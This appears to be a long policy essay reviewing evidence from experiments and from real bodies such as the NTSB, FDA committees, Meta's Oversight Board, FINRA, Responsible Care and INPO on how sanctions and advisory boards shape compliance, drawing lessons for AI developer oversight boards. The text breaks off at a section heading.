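Sanctions can make people behave as though they trusted one another, but they also give each person a reason to doubt the others' motives. In 2006, Laetitia Mulder and colleagues studied this by introducing a sanction for not cooperating and then removing it. Participants who had played under the sanction trusted the others less afterwards than participants who had never had one. Where trust had been high at the start, they also cooperated less. They seem to have concluded that the others had contributed only to avoid the penalty.

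If that effect is general, a temporary sanction could leave a group worse off than no sanction. Fehr and Gächter's results allow a rough check. Four of their fixed groups played with punishment first, and after losing it they contributed 7.4 tokens on average, almost the same as the 7.6 contributed by the six groups that had not yet played with punishment. In the reshuffled groups the difference was larger, 3.4 against 4.5, but it rests on only three sessions. Groups lost the benefits of punishment as soon as they could no longer punish, but there is no clear sign that losing it did further harm.

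In a 2013 meta-analysis, Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange statistically combined many experiments from 18 societies and found that punishment raised cooperation more in high-trust societies than in low-trust ones. This fits Herrmann and colleagues' finding about revenge, since people who trust their fellow citizens may be more likely to see punishment as a fair response to free riding.

Larissa Batrancea and colleagues (2019) asked people in 44 countries to imagine paying tax in an invented country, and varied how trustworthy its tax authority was and how good it was at catching evaders. People intended to pay more tax when the authority was more trustworthy and when it was better at catching evaders, but its ability to catch evaders made less difference when trust was already high. The participants only said what they would do, and some might behave differently with their own money.

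The three studies measure different kinds of trust, so they disagree less than they seem to about whether trust and sanctions help or hinder each other. Mulder and colleagues measured trust in the other players' motives after a sanction had ended, which could fall even though the sanction worked well while it lasted. Balliet and Van Lange compared levels of trust across societies, which a single board could hardly change. An AI board has most control over the kind that Batrancea and colleagues studied. The board could earn developers' trust by giving reasons for its decisions and hearing appeals, and might then need to penalise them less often. It would still be wise not to let its sanctions lapse suddenly, because each developer might assume that only fear of a penalty had restrained its rivals.

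### Unanimity among people who want the same result

In the games above, players gain at one another's expense, but experiments on juries and committees usually pay all members when the group reaches the right answer, which isolates the effect of the voting rule. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction that requiring unanimity leads jurors to vote against their own evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, they formed groups of three or six, gave each member a private clue that was usually right, and required either a majority or a unanimous vote to "convict".

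When conviction required a unanimous vote, many members whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict anyway, much as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule. People don't calculate perfectly, and under unanimity a single vote to acquit, even a mistaken one, prevents a conviction. A board that needed unanimity to stop a model would probably stop few safe models, but it could also fail to stop dangerous ones.

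Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and John Morgan found in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005) that groups that had to be unanimous were about as quick as groups that decided by majority, despite unanimity's reputation for being slow. In one task, groups of five students had to notice when the mix of coloured balls in an urn had changed. In the other, they set interest rates for a simulated economy. Groups did better than individuals on average and took no longer to act.

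This result applies better to a board of independent experts than to one with company delegates. All five students shared the reward for a good decision, so none of them gained by holding out. A board member whose employer would lose money from a stop could use the unanimity requirement to delay it.

### AI agents in the same games

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, tested agents built on large language models in a repeated public goods game. As in the experiment by Gürerk and his co-authors, players could choose an institution with sanctions. Some models reached and sustained high cooperation. In others cooperation fluctuated or declined, and some followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated poorly, while some models without this feature cooperated well.

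The experiment gives evidence about how those models behave as agents, which matters to anyone who plans to have many of them work together. Newer models may behave differently, since developers have replaced the o1 series several times. The results cannot substitute for evidence about AI companies, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about public goods games and have no investors or market share to lose.

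### From students to AI companies

Francesco Guala (2010) doubts that even the findings about people extend far outside the laboratory. He accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments, but finds little ethnographic or historical evidence that it sustains cooperation elsewhere. Communities that manage a shared resource well typically find ways to keep the burden of imposing sanctions low, and their members expect to deal with one another indefinitely. This is an argument for giving a board its own inspectors and budget, so that no developer has to bear the burden of punishing another.

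The laboratory experiments involved small sums. Students earned an average of $34 for about two hours in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, and about $16 for 80 minutes in Tyran and Feld's. A student can afford to give up a dollar out of indignation or loyalty to a vote. A developer that expects to gain billions by breaking a rule has far more reason to work out whether it will get away with it, so the results for mild penalties may apply less well to developers than those for severe ones.

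Students also decide for themselves, whereas a company's decision passes through managers, lawyers and directors. These people may restrain a chief executive who wants revenge, or stop a principled one from punishing a reckless competitor, particularly if the competitor could sue under antitrust law.

In most of these games, the players have the same number of tokens and the same power to punish. If one of the four players in the first example had 80 tokens instead of 20, she would save 48 by contributing nothing, and the others would have to spend more than 16 between them to deter her, instead of a little over four. Frontier developers differ at least as much in computing power and money, and the largest would be the hardest to discipline.

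Finally, the players see exactly what everyone else has contributed, but there is no such direct measure of how much care an AI developer has taken. Even embedded evaluators would have to judge the quality of a developer's safety work. An honest developer may have an accident that looks like negligence, so some penalties would fall on the innocent.

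## Advisory boards in other fields: how often their advice is followed

Unlike students in a laboratory, regulators, ministers and companies receive advice while voters or shareholders are watching, and following it can require large sacrifices. Several boards and outside researchers have counted how often recipients follow the advice. Most published rates are between 70 and 90 percent, which is high for bodies that can't compel anyone. But a board can also get a high rate by recommending only what the recipient already planned to do.

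### Accident investigators and the aviation regulator

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It can't make rules, so it sends recommendations to those who can, above all the Federal Aviation Administration. The Department of Transportation and its agencies have 90 days to reply, and the NTSB publishes their replies. Its members then vote on whether the response is acceptable. They keep the recommendation open until the recipient has acted or made clear that it won't, and the result appears in a public database.

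In its first 52 years the NTSB issued more than 14,900 recommendations, and recipients acted favourably on over 80 percent of them, according to the trade magazine ISHN. The rate depends heavily on what one counts. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations that the board closed that year as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 percent. For the FAA alone the figures were 9 and 6, or 60 percent. Both rates exclude recommendations that a recipient has resisted but the board has kept open, and the FAA had 60 of those at the end of the year. Because these had built up over a long time, it would be unfair to add them to one year's refusals, but leaving them out makes the FAA's record look better than it is.

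In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues examined 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. Nearly a quarter ended with the board marking the FAA's action unacceptable or replacing the recommendation after another crash.

Even accepted advice can take years to carry out. News21, a student journalism project, found in 2010 that the average time to carry out a recommendation had risen from 3.4 to 5.4 years over a decade. At that pace, an AI developer would retire the model that prompted a recommendation long before adopting the recommendation.

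The refusal with the worst consequences concerns ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The NTSB urged the FAA to adopt it in 2008, and repeated the recommendation for commuter and on-demand flights after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019. The trade publication The Air Current reports that the FAA preferred to encourage voluntary use and, when the NTSB called that insufficient, took almost a year and a half to reply that its existing rules were adequate. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), told senators that the equipment would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, instead of 19.5. The helicopter's crew, who had no warning, would have had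 48 seconds.

The FAA now says it will begin writing a rule. It replied to the NTSB's recommendations on the last day of the 90-day period, and many of its replies promise only a review or evaluation. On 17 November 2026 two senators announced an agreement to require the equipment on airliners and other civilian aircraft, though lawmakers had not settled the rules for military ones (Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). If the bill passes, it will have taken 18 years, a disaster and an act of Congress for the NTSB's recommendation to be adopted. An earlier collision-avoidance system, which the board first recommended in 1969, also took two decades and a congressional mandate.

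Rejecting an adviser's recommendation isn't always a mistake. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency must weigh the costs of a major rule against its benefits, while the NTSB may recommend whatever it thinks would improve safety. Regulators should reject some recommendations from an adviser that doesn't have to consider costs, and the same would be true of an AI board whose mandate covered only safety.

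The acceptance rate also leaves out changes that companies make before the NTSB recommends anything. The board counted 356 such "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after a light rail vehicle ran into the end of the track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the transit agency worked with investigators and cut the speed limit for trains approaching its terminal stations from 15 miles an hour to 5.

### Drug committees at the Food and Drug Administration

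The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. In difficult cases it can convene an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied all 409 meetings of its drug committees from 2010 to 2021. In the 298 cases where they could compare a vote with the FDA's action, the two agreed 88 percent of the time.

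For first approvals of new drugs, the result depends on how long one waits.

| Committee's vote | FDA's decision agreed after one year | FDA's decision agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because Daval and colleagues left out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced. After one year, the FDA had followed favourable and unfavourable votes about equally often. Later approvals in both groups raised the rate for favourable votes and lowered the rate for unfavourable ones. Half of the approvals of drugs that a committee had opposed came more than 700 days after the vote, by which time the company might have had new evidence. The 67 percent figure therefore makes it look as if the FDA simply overruled its advisers more often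 than it did. However, the FDA usually didn't ask the committee to review the new evidence.

An earlier study covering 2008–2015, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that the FDA was more cautious than its advisory committees when they disagreed. It followed each vote for only a year, which probably explains much of the difference.

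In 2025 the FDA went against three of its advisory committees' seven votes, compared with 16 percent of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, since a steady rate of 16 percent would produce three or more disagreements in seven about 9 percent of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is better established. Daval and colleagues counted 50 in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and Jefferies believes the FDA decided in September 2025 to stop holding them for individual drugs, which would leave no committee votes on those drugs to follow or reject.

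### The selection problem

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The committees may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict its decision, or the FDA may organise meetings in a way that favours the answer it wants. The advice affects the FDA's decision only in the first case. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets the decline in meetings as a sign that the agency chooses strategically when to seek outside advice.

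Advisers also choose which ideas to recommend. Suppose an AI company's board has 100 ideas for making its models safer. The company already plans to carry out 60 of them, would adopt another 20 if the board recommended them, and would refuse the remaining 20 even if the board recommended them.

| What the board recommends | Recommendations | Acceptance rate | Changes due to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
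| Everything | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Everything except what the company would refuse | 80 | 100% | 20 |
| Only what the company already plans | 60 | 100% | None |

The most timid board has all its advice followed but has no influence, while the boldest has its advice followed least often. A board may become timid without any dishonesty, because its members prefer to spend their time on proposals that have a chance of being accepted. The advice lost this way is never given, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's theory a biased adviser makes claims that lose credibility.

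The best evidence of influence comes from cases where the recipient had committed to one course before the advice and then took another. The FAA's published refusals provide half of that evidence, because they record the agency's position. For most advisory boards inside companies, outsiders don't know what management intended before the advice, so they could learn little about the board's influence from a published acceptance rate.

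### Governments that must explain a refusal

A duty to respond is meant to make advice harder to reject, because the recipient must defend a refusal in public. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 imposes this duty on the government. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a carbon budget, or legal cap on the country's emissions, for each five-year period. If ministers propose a different level, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must respond.

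Ministers set each of the first six carbon budgets in line with the committee's advice, but they have been much slower to adopt policies that would meet those budgets. In July 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emission cuts Britain needed to reach its 2030 target. One reason is probably that a carbon budget binds a government ten years or more in the future, whereas a policy on home heating or farming annoys voters now. An AI company might likewise accept a board's long-term safety goals without argument but resist a delay to next month's release.

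The committee's success with the budgets also owes something to the rest of the Act. The Act sets a binding target for 2050 and requires ministers to prepare plans for meeting the budgets, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that their plans fell short of the law. The committee's separate effect cannot be observed directly, because there is no Britain with the same Act and no committee to compare against. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) instead examined how members of Parliament used the committee's work, and found that they relied on it as a source of trusted information. This is evidence that the committee shaped the debate, but only indirect evidence of its effect on emissions.

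About 50 countries have a national fiscal council, an independent body that checks the government's budget forecasts or its compliance with limits on borrowing. Some governments must follow the council's assessment or explain why they haven't. *Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that countries with councils tended to produce more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and to comply better with their fiscal rules.

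There are good reasons to doubt that the councils caused all of this association. A government that already wants to control its borrowing is more likely to create a council. Many European countries also set theirs up after the debt crisis of the early 2010s, when they were adopting stricter rules and facing nervous lenders, so a comparison of the years before and after includes the effects of all these changes.

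Two disputes show more clearly what a council can do. In October 2018 Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office refused to endorse the government's growth forecast for the following year. The finance minister, who had a duty to respond, explained himself to Parliament but kept the forecast. Two months later the government lowered it from 1.5 to 1 percent, after the European Commission had threatened disciplinary action and investors had demanded higher interest. This outside pressure probably did more to change the forecast than the duty to respond.

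In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from its fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government bonds, the chancellor lost his job and his successor reversed most of the cuts. In 2024 Parliament passed a law requiring an independent assessment of major tax and spending measures. An AI board would need a similar rule that developers must consult it before releasing a model, because a duty to answer advice does little good if the recipient can avoid receiving any.

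### Meta's Oversight Board: binding rulings and optional advice

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on whether to remove or restore particular posts, unless doing so would break the law. When the Board recommends a change to Meta's general policies, Meta must reply in public but may refuse. The same members deal with the same company in both cases, so comparing how often Meta complies in each avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between fields.

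In 2023, the Board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta took the video down but declined to follow the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

Two members of the Board, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. They say Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of the recommendations, in whole or in part. They give no compliance rate for the binding decisions, but compliance is easy to check by seeing whether a post is online. It is also unusually easy to see whether these decisions changed the outcome, because Meta's original decision is on record.

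The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations and puts 74 percent of them in a single category that covers recommendations implemented, in progress, or reported by Meta as "work it already does". Work Meta was already doing can't be evidence of the Board's influence, and changes in progress may never be finished. For the second half of 2025, Meta reported on 73 recommendations about its policies and their enforcement. It had completed 13 and was still working on 47, while most of the rest were long-term projects. Many easier recommendations had probably left the list by then, so the completion rate since 2021 should be higher than 13 in 73.

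According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board requires proof that Meta has made a change. But Meta supplies the proof and the Board judges it, and both look better if the share of recommendations followed is high.

Critics object that Meta funds its Oversight Board and decides what the Board may review. The Board can rule on a post, for example, but not on the algorithms that determine how many people see it. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Board in 2019 and has since added more. The trust prevents Meta from cutting off funds overnight, but the Board still depends on Meta's next payment. Meta can also make its largest decisions without the Board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the Board for a formal opinion. The Board later criticised the changes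 as hasty.

Yoshino and Lemos nevertheless think that AI companies should copy much of the design. They recommend an independent body with:

- funding that the company can't revoke;
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause;
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change;
- published decisions with reasons;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both.

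They judge Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust by this standard. They welcome the majority that directors chosen by the Trust now hold on the company's board, but object that the Trust's governing agreement is secret and that trustees serve for only one year. The criticisms are fair, although both writers have a professional interest in the model they recommend and admit that their own Board is "far from perfect".

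The model is hard to apply to AI because Meta agreed to be bound only by rulings on individual posts. Restoring one post does Meta almost no harm, and the company kept control of the rules that apply to billions of others. An AI company could similarly let a board settle individual users' complaints while management decided which models to train and release. A binding power to hold back a model would harm the company far more than any ruling on a post has harmed Meta, so Meta's compliance on posts is weak evidence that an AI developer would comply.

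### Advice on dangerous research

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the government on biological research that could do serious harm. It takes up issues at the government's request, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. It has no power over laboratories, funding or journals.

The board's best-known case began in 2011, when two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The board recommended that journals publish the results without the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 officials asked it to consider revised manuscripts, and it reversed itself, supporting full publication unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both papers appeared in full. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained that officials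 had arranged the second meeting to produce the result they wanted. Other members said the revised papers and new information had changed their minds. A simple acceptance rate would count the final vote as advice that the government followed.

In July 2014, during the worst American biosafety crisis in years, officials dismissed 11 of the board's 23 members by email, and two of them said they had no warning (Begley and Morgan (2014)). Even if the turnover had an innocent explanation, it showed the remaining members how easily the government could replace them. Fiscal councils also risk retaliation from the governments they advise. Hungary's government cut off most of its council's funding in 2010 after the council criticised the government's budget.

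In January 2023 the biosecurity board advised the government to look beyond its short list of regulated pathogens and review any research that could make a pathogen much more dangerous. A policy that partly did this was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement, issued on 28 July 2026, drops the limited list and considers the potential consequences of the research (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). That resembles the board's proposal, but the new policy goes further and says that the government should not support "dangerous gain-of-function" research at all (ASPR, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, 2026). The board may have influenced the new policy, or the president's order may have led to the same result without it.

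Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would go beyond advice by creating an independent board whose approval the government would need before funding high-risk research, according to the GAO, the congressional audit office. This would in effect let the board stop such research when it is publicly funded.

### What makes advice harder to ignore

The NTSB has most of the features that advocates of advisory boards ask for. It tracks its recommendations in public, the Department of Transportation has to reply to them, its investigators can examine the wreckage, and the FAA can turn a recommendation into a binding rule. The biosecurity board has had almost none of these features, and its influence is hard to find. But so few boards have been studied closely that nobody can separate the effect of one feature from those of the others, and the evidence for each is weaker than the contrast between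 these two boards suggests.

Public tracking most visibly affects outsiders. Journalists could count the FAA's refusals, and Congress could draft a bill around the NTSB's recommendations, because the correspondence was public. But no study has compared the same board with and without a public record, and the FAA refused the ADS-B In recommendations for years even though its letters were public.

Bodies that have a duty to respond to advice do respond, although some responses are vague and late. Cross-country research on fiscal councils offers a little support for the view that such a duty also changes behaviour. A reply is probably most useful when somebody with power reads it, as Italy's dispute with the European Commission suggests.

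The case for investigative access rests mainly on reasoning. The NTSB reads flight recorders and tests broken parts in its own laboratories, so the FAA can seldom dispute its account of what happened and has to argue about cost or the proposed remedy. An AI board that depended on the developer's test results could lose the argument over the facts before it got to the remedy. Access doesn't guarantee agreement, though, since the NTSB had plenty of evidence about collisions and the FAA still disagreed.

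The FDA's committees advise an agency that can already block a drug, loses no sales by doing so, and gains public credibility when it agrees with independent experts. An AI developer that accepts advice to delay a model must itself bear the cost of the delay, so the FDA's 88 percent is weak evidence of how often developers would follow advice. Meta and Axon are closer comparisons. Axon took its board's advice on face recognition but not on armed drones. The FDA's record is a better guide to how an AI regulator with the power to act would treat advice. A law can also make the experts' advice an upper limit, as American law does with scientists' recommendations on fish catches.

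A board that issued many recommendations could test whether requiring a public reply makes a developer more likely to follow them. It could randomly choose half of the recommendations to require a reply, then compare how many from each half the developer had carried out a year later. The board would have to write all of the recommendations before choosing, because otherwise its members might save the difficult ones for the half that required a reply.

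## Boards that can punish: finance, chemicals, nuclear power and trade

A company that rejects an advisory board's recommendation usually risks little more than criticism. Other boards can fine a member, expel it or let other members retaliate against it. These penalties usually need an outside power to act when a member ignores the board, and they work best when a member can't leave without losing something it needs.

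| Body | Strongest sanction | Backstop | What a member loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Expelling a firm | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The right to sell securities to the public |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Expulsion, unused in its first decade | None | Membership of a trade association |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | A failing grade and a warning to the regulator | The nuclear regulator and the industry's insurer | Probably its insurance |
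| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Reporting a state to the UN Security Council | The Security Council | Most civilian nuclear trade |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Permission for the injured member to retaliate | The injured member's own tariffs | Guaranteed terms of access to other markets |

### How FINRA disciplines stockbrokers

Federal law requires nearly every American firm that sells securities to the public to belong to FINRA, the model for Hassabis's AI standards body. Public governors outnumber industry governors on its board, but the industry seats favour large firms. Members elect three governors from small firms, one from mid-sized firms and three from large ones. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reports more than 2,900 small firms and about 150 large ones, so a large firm's vote counts almost twenty times as much as a small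 firm's. The large firms, however, employ most of the brokers.

A disciplinary case can go through five stages.

1. FINRA opens an investigation after a customer's complaint, a routine examination or a suspicious pattern of trading. It can demand documents and testimony, and can bar a broker who refuses.
2. Most cases end in a settlement. In one example from FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025), Hoopoe Capital Markets accepted a censure and a $20,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings.
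3. If the two sides don't settle, the enforcement staff file a formal complaint, which a separate office must first approve. A FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people with experience in the industry hear the case.
4. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which includes members from outside the industry.
5. The firm or broker can then appeal to the SEC, which can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty but can't increase it, and after that to a federal court.

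FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives the results for five years. The totals include some cases that FINRA handled for stock exchanges.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and surrendered profits | $60.7m | $97.9m | $64.4m | $103.2m | $75.6m |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |
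| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

FINRA expelled 19 firms in those five years, or roughly one firm in 800 each year, but barred 1,102 people. It can remove a dishonest broker without closing a firm that employs hundreds of honest ones. An AI board with a similar power could bar an executive who had lied to its inspectors, which would punish the executive severely without stopping the company's work.

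A board that keeps the fines it collects might impose them to raise money. FINRA limits this incentive by restricting how it spends fine money. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the fines at $74.2 million and lists permitted uses that include educating investors, training staff and refilling depleted reserves.

### Repeat offenders and small firms

Evidence suggests that FINRA's penalties often fail to keep repeat offenders out of the industry. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44 percent of those who did found another in the industry within a year.

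The firms that hired these advisers could have known their records, because FINRA publishes them. Publicity does little to deter an adviser if some employers don't mind a bad record. Since 2022 FINRA has been able to order firms with the worst histories to set aside money that they can't withdraw without its consent, which penalises the employer before another customer loses money.

Small firms have long complained that FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight back. A count by the law firm CSG Law, reported by InvestmentNews, gives the complaint some support. In 2025 FINRA filed 103 formal actions against small firms, 27 percent more than the year before, while its actions against large firms fell by more than 30 percent. CSG Law also found that actions against small firms had risen by more than 90 percent since 2020. FINRA disputes that figure but acknowledges a smaller increase.

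These counts don't prove bias. FINRA's 103 actions amount to about one for every 28 small firms, and small firms may break more rules because they have fewer staff to check compliance. Large firms also pay some of the biggest fines. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* records a $20 million fine for UBS Financial Services over its anti-money-laundering controls. The same page reports that FINRA expelled the little-known Reid & Rudiger and barred its cofounders.

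The two cases involved different conduct, but they illustrate why a board may hesitate to expel a large member. If FINRA expelled UBS Financial, many customers would have to move their accounts. Expelling a small firm would cause much less disruption, so the threat of expulsion is more believable.

### Alpine Securities and the need for a public supervisor

FINRA is a private corporation, but the SEC approves most changes to its rules and can rewrite the rules itself. A recent lawsuit suggests that FINRA also needs the SEC's supervision to keep its most severe sanction, expelling a member. In 2022 FINRA penalised Alpine Securities, a member firm, and ordered it to stop breaking the rules. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had disobeyed the order and sought to expel it through a fast-track procedure. The expulsion would take effect before the SEC had reviewed it, according to the Yale Journal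 on Regulation.

Alpine argued that FINRA was exercising government power without enough government control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court agreed in part, barring FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out (Stradley Ronon, *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, 2024). The court thought Alpine would probably win under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government's ability to hand its powers to private bodies. WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority* adds that expulsion would in effect have shut the firm out of the securities industry, so a later victory might have come too late.

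The ruling is narrow and preliminary. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reports that all three judges agreed to protect Alpine from immediate expulsion but split two to one over FINRA's wider authority. FINRA can still fine and suspend members. Its spokeswoman said in Bloomberg Law's *Finra Likely to Amend Expulsion Practices in Wake of Ruling* that FINRA could meet the court's requirements.

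If Congress made membership of an AI standards body compulsory, a developer facing expulsion could make the same argument. The voluntary authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would probably avoid this constitutional problem, but only because its members could leave and keep releasing models.

### Responsible Care: a scheme without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 practices, but they could set their own targets for cutting pollution and assessed their own progress. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel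 persistent offenders but had expelled nobody by the late 1990s.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The data included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

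King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They estimated how much pollution a plant would normally release given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by the gap between its actual and expected pollution. They combined these scores by company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved, allowing for differences such as size and earlier pollution.

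Members improved more slowly than non-members. In a second analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, membership made no reliable difference, but this test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore don't firmly conclude that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it didn't help members improve faster.

The comparison may miss a benefit to the whole industry. Toxic releases, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members began to improve faster after Responsible Care started. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. They also found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, although members may have reported their pollution more fully at the start.

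Later research is mixed. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

The same pair found a benefit in a companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent from an implied rate of about 4.3 without the programme. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents, or about 15 percent of that rate. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by influencing whether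 a company joins. This is doubtful, because managers under pressure from regulators may also repair dangerous equipment.

If both results are right, self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, so managers have a reason to follow safety advice from their peers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. An AI developer might likewise take a board's advice on protecting its model weights from thieves more seriously than advice on risks to the public.

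From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no detectable effect on pollution at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that it did not significantly reduce accidents either. Confirming that a company follows a code achieves little if the code doesn't require lower emissions or if companies that fail face no consequences. Both problems could affect the external auditors that signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire.

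Responsible Care improved the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one company did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began. This was a real achievement if investors were right to believe that accidents had become less likely at those other firms. But a scheme can also reassure outsiders by making careless members harder to tell from careful ones.

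### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: peers, an insurer and a regulator

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its directors are mostly chief executives of the companies it inspects. The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked at the time.

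About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They prepared for two weeks, spent two weeks at the site and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

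The public never saw the grades. Once a year INPO's president read them out in a private room to the chief executives of all 26 utilities, and any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The embarrassment mattered because the executives knew that another accident could ruin them all.

The industry's mutual insurer added to INPO's pressure on plants by charging lower premiums to those with better grades. It also required utilities to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried to prove equivalence. INPO reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant.

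The case that established INPO's authority began in December 1984, when its inspectors reported widespread problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff slept on the job. INPO wrote letters, held meetings and sent more inspectors, but the utility's response didn't satisfy it. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987, more than two years after INPO's first warning. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the utility's recovery plan, and this peer pressure helped to remove several top executives.

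### Did INPO make reactors safer?

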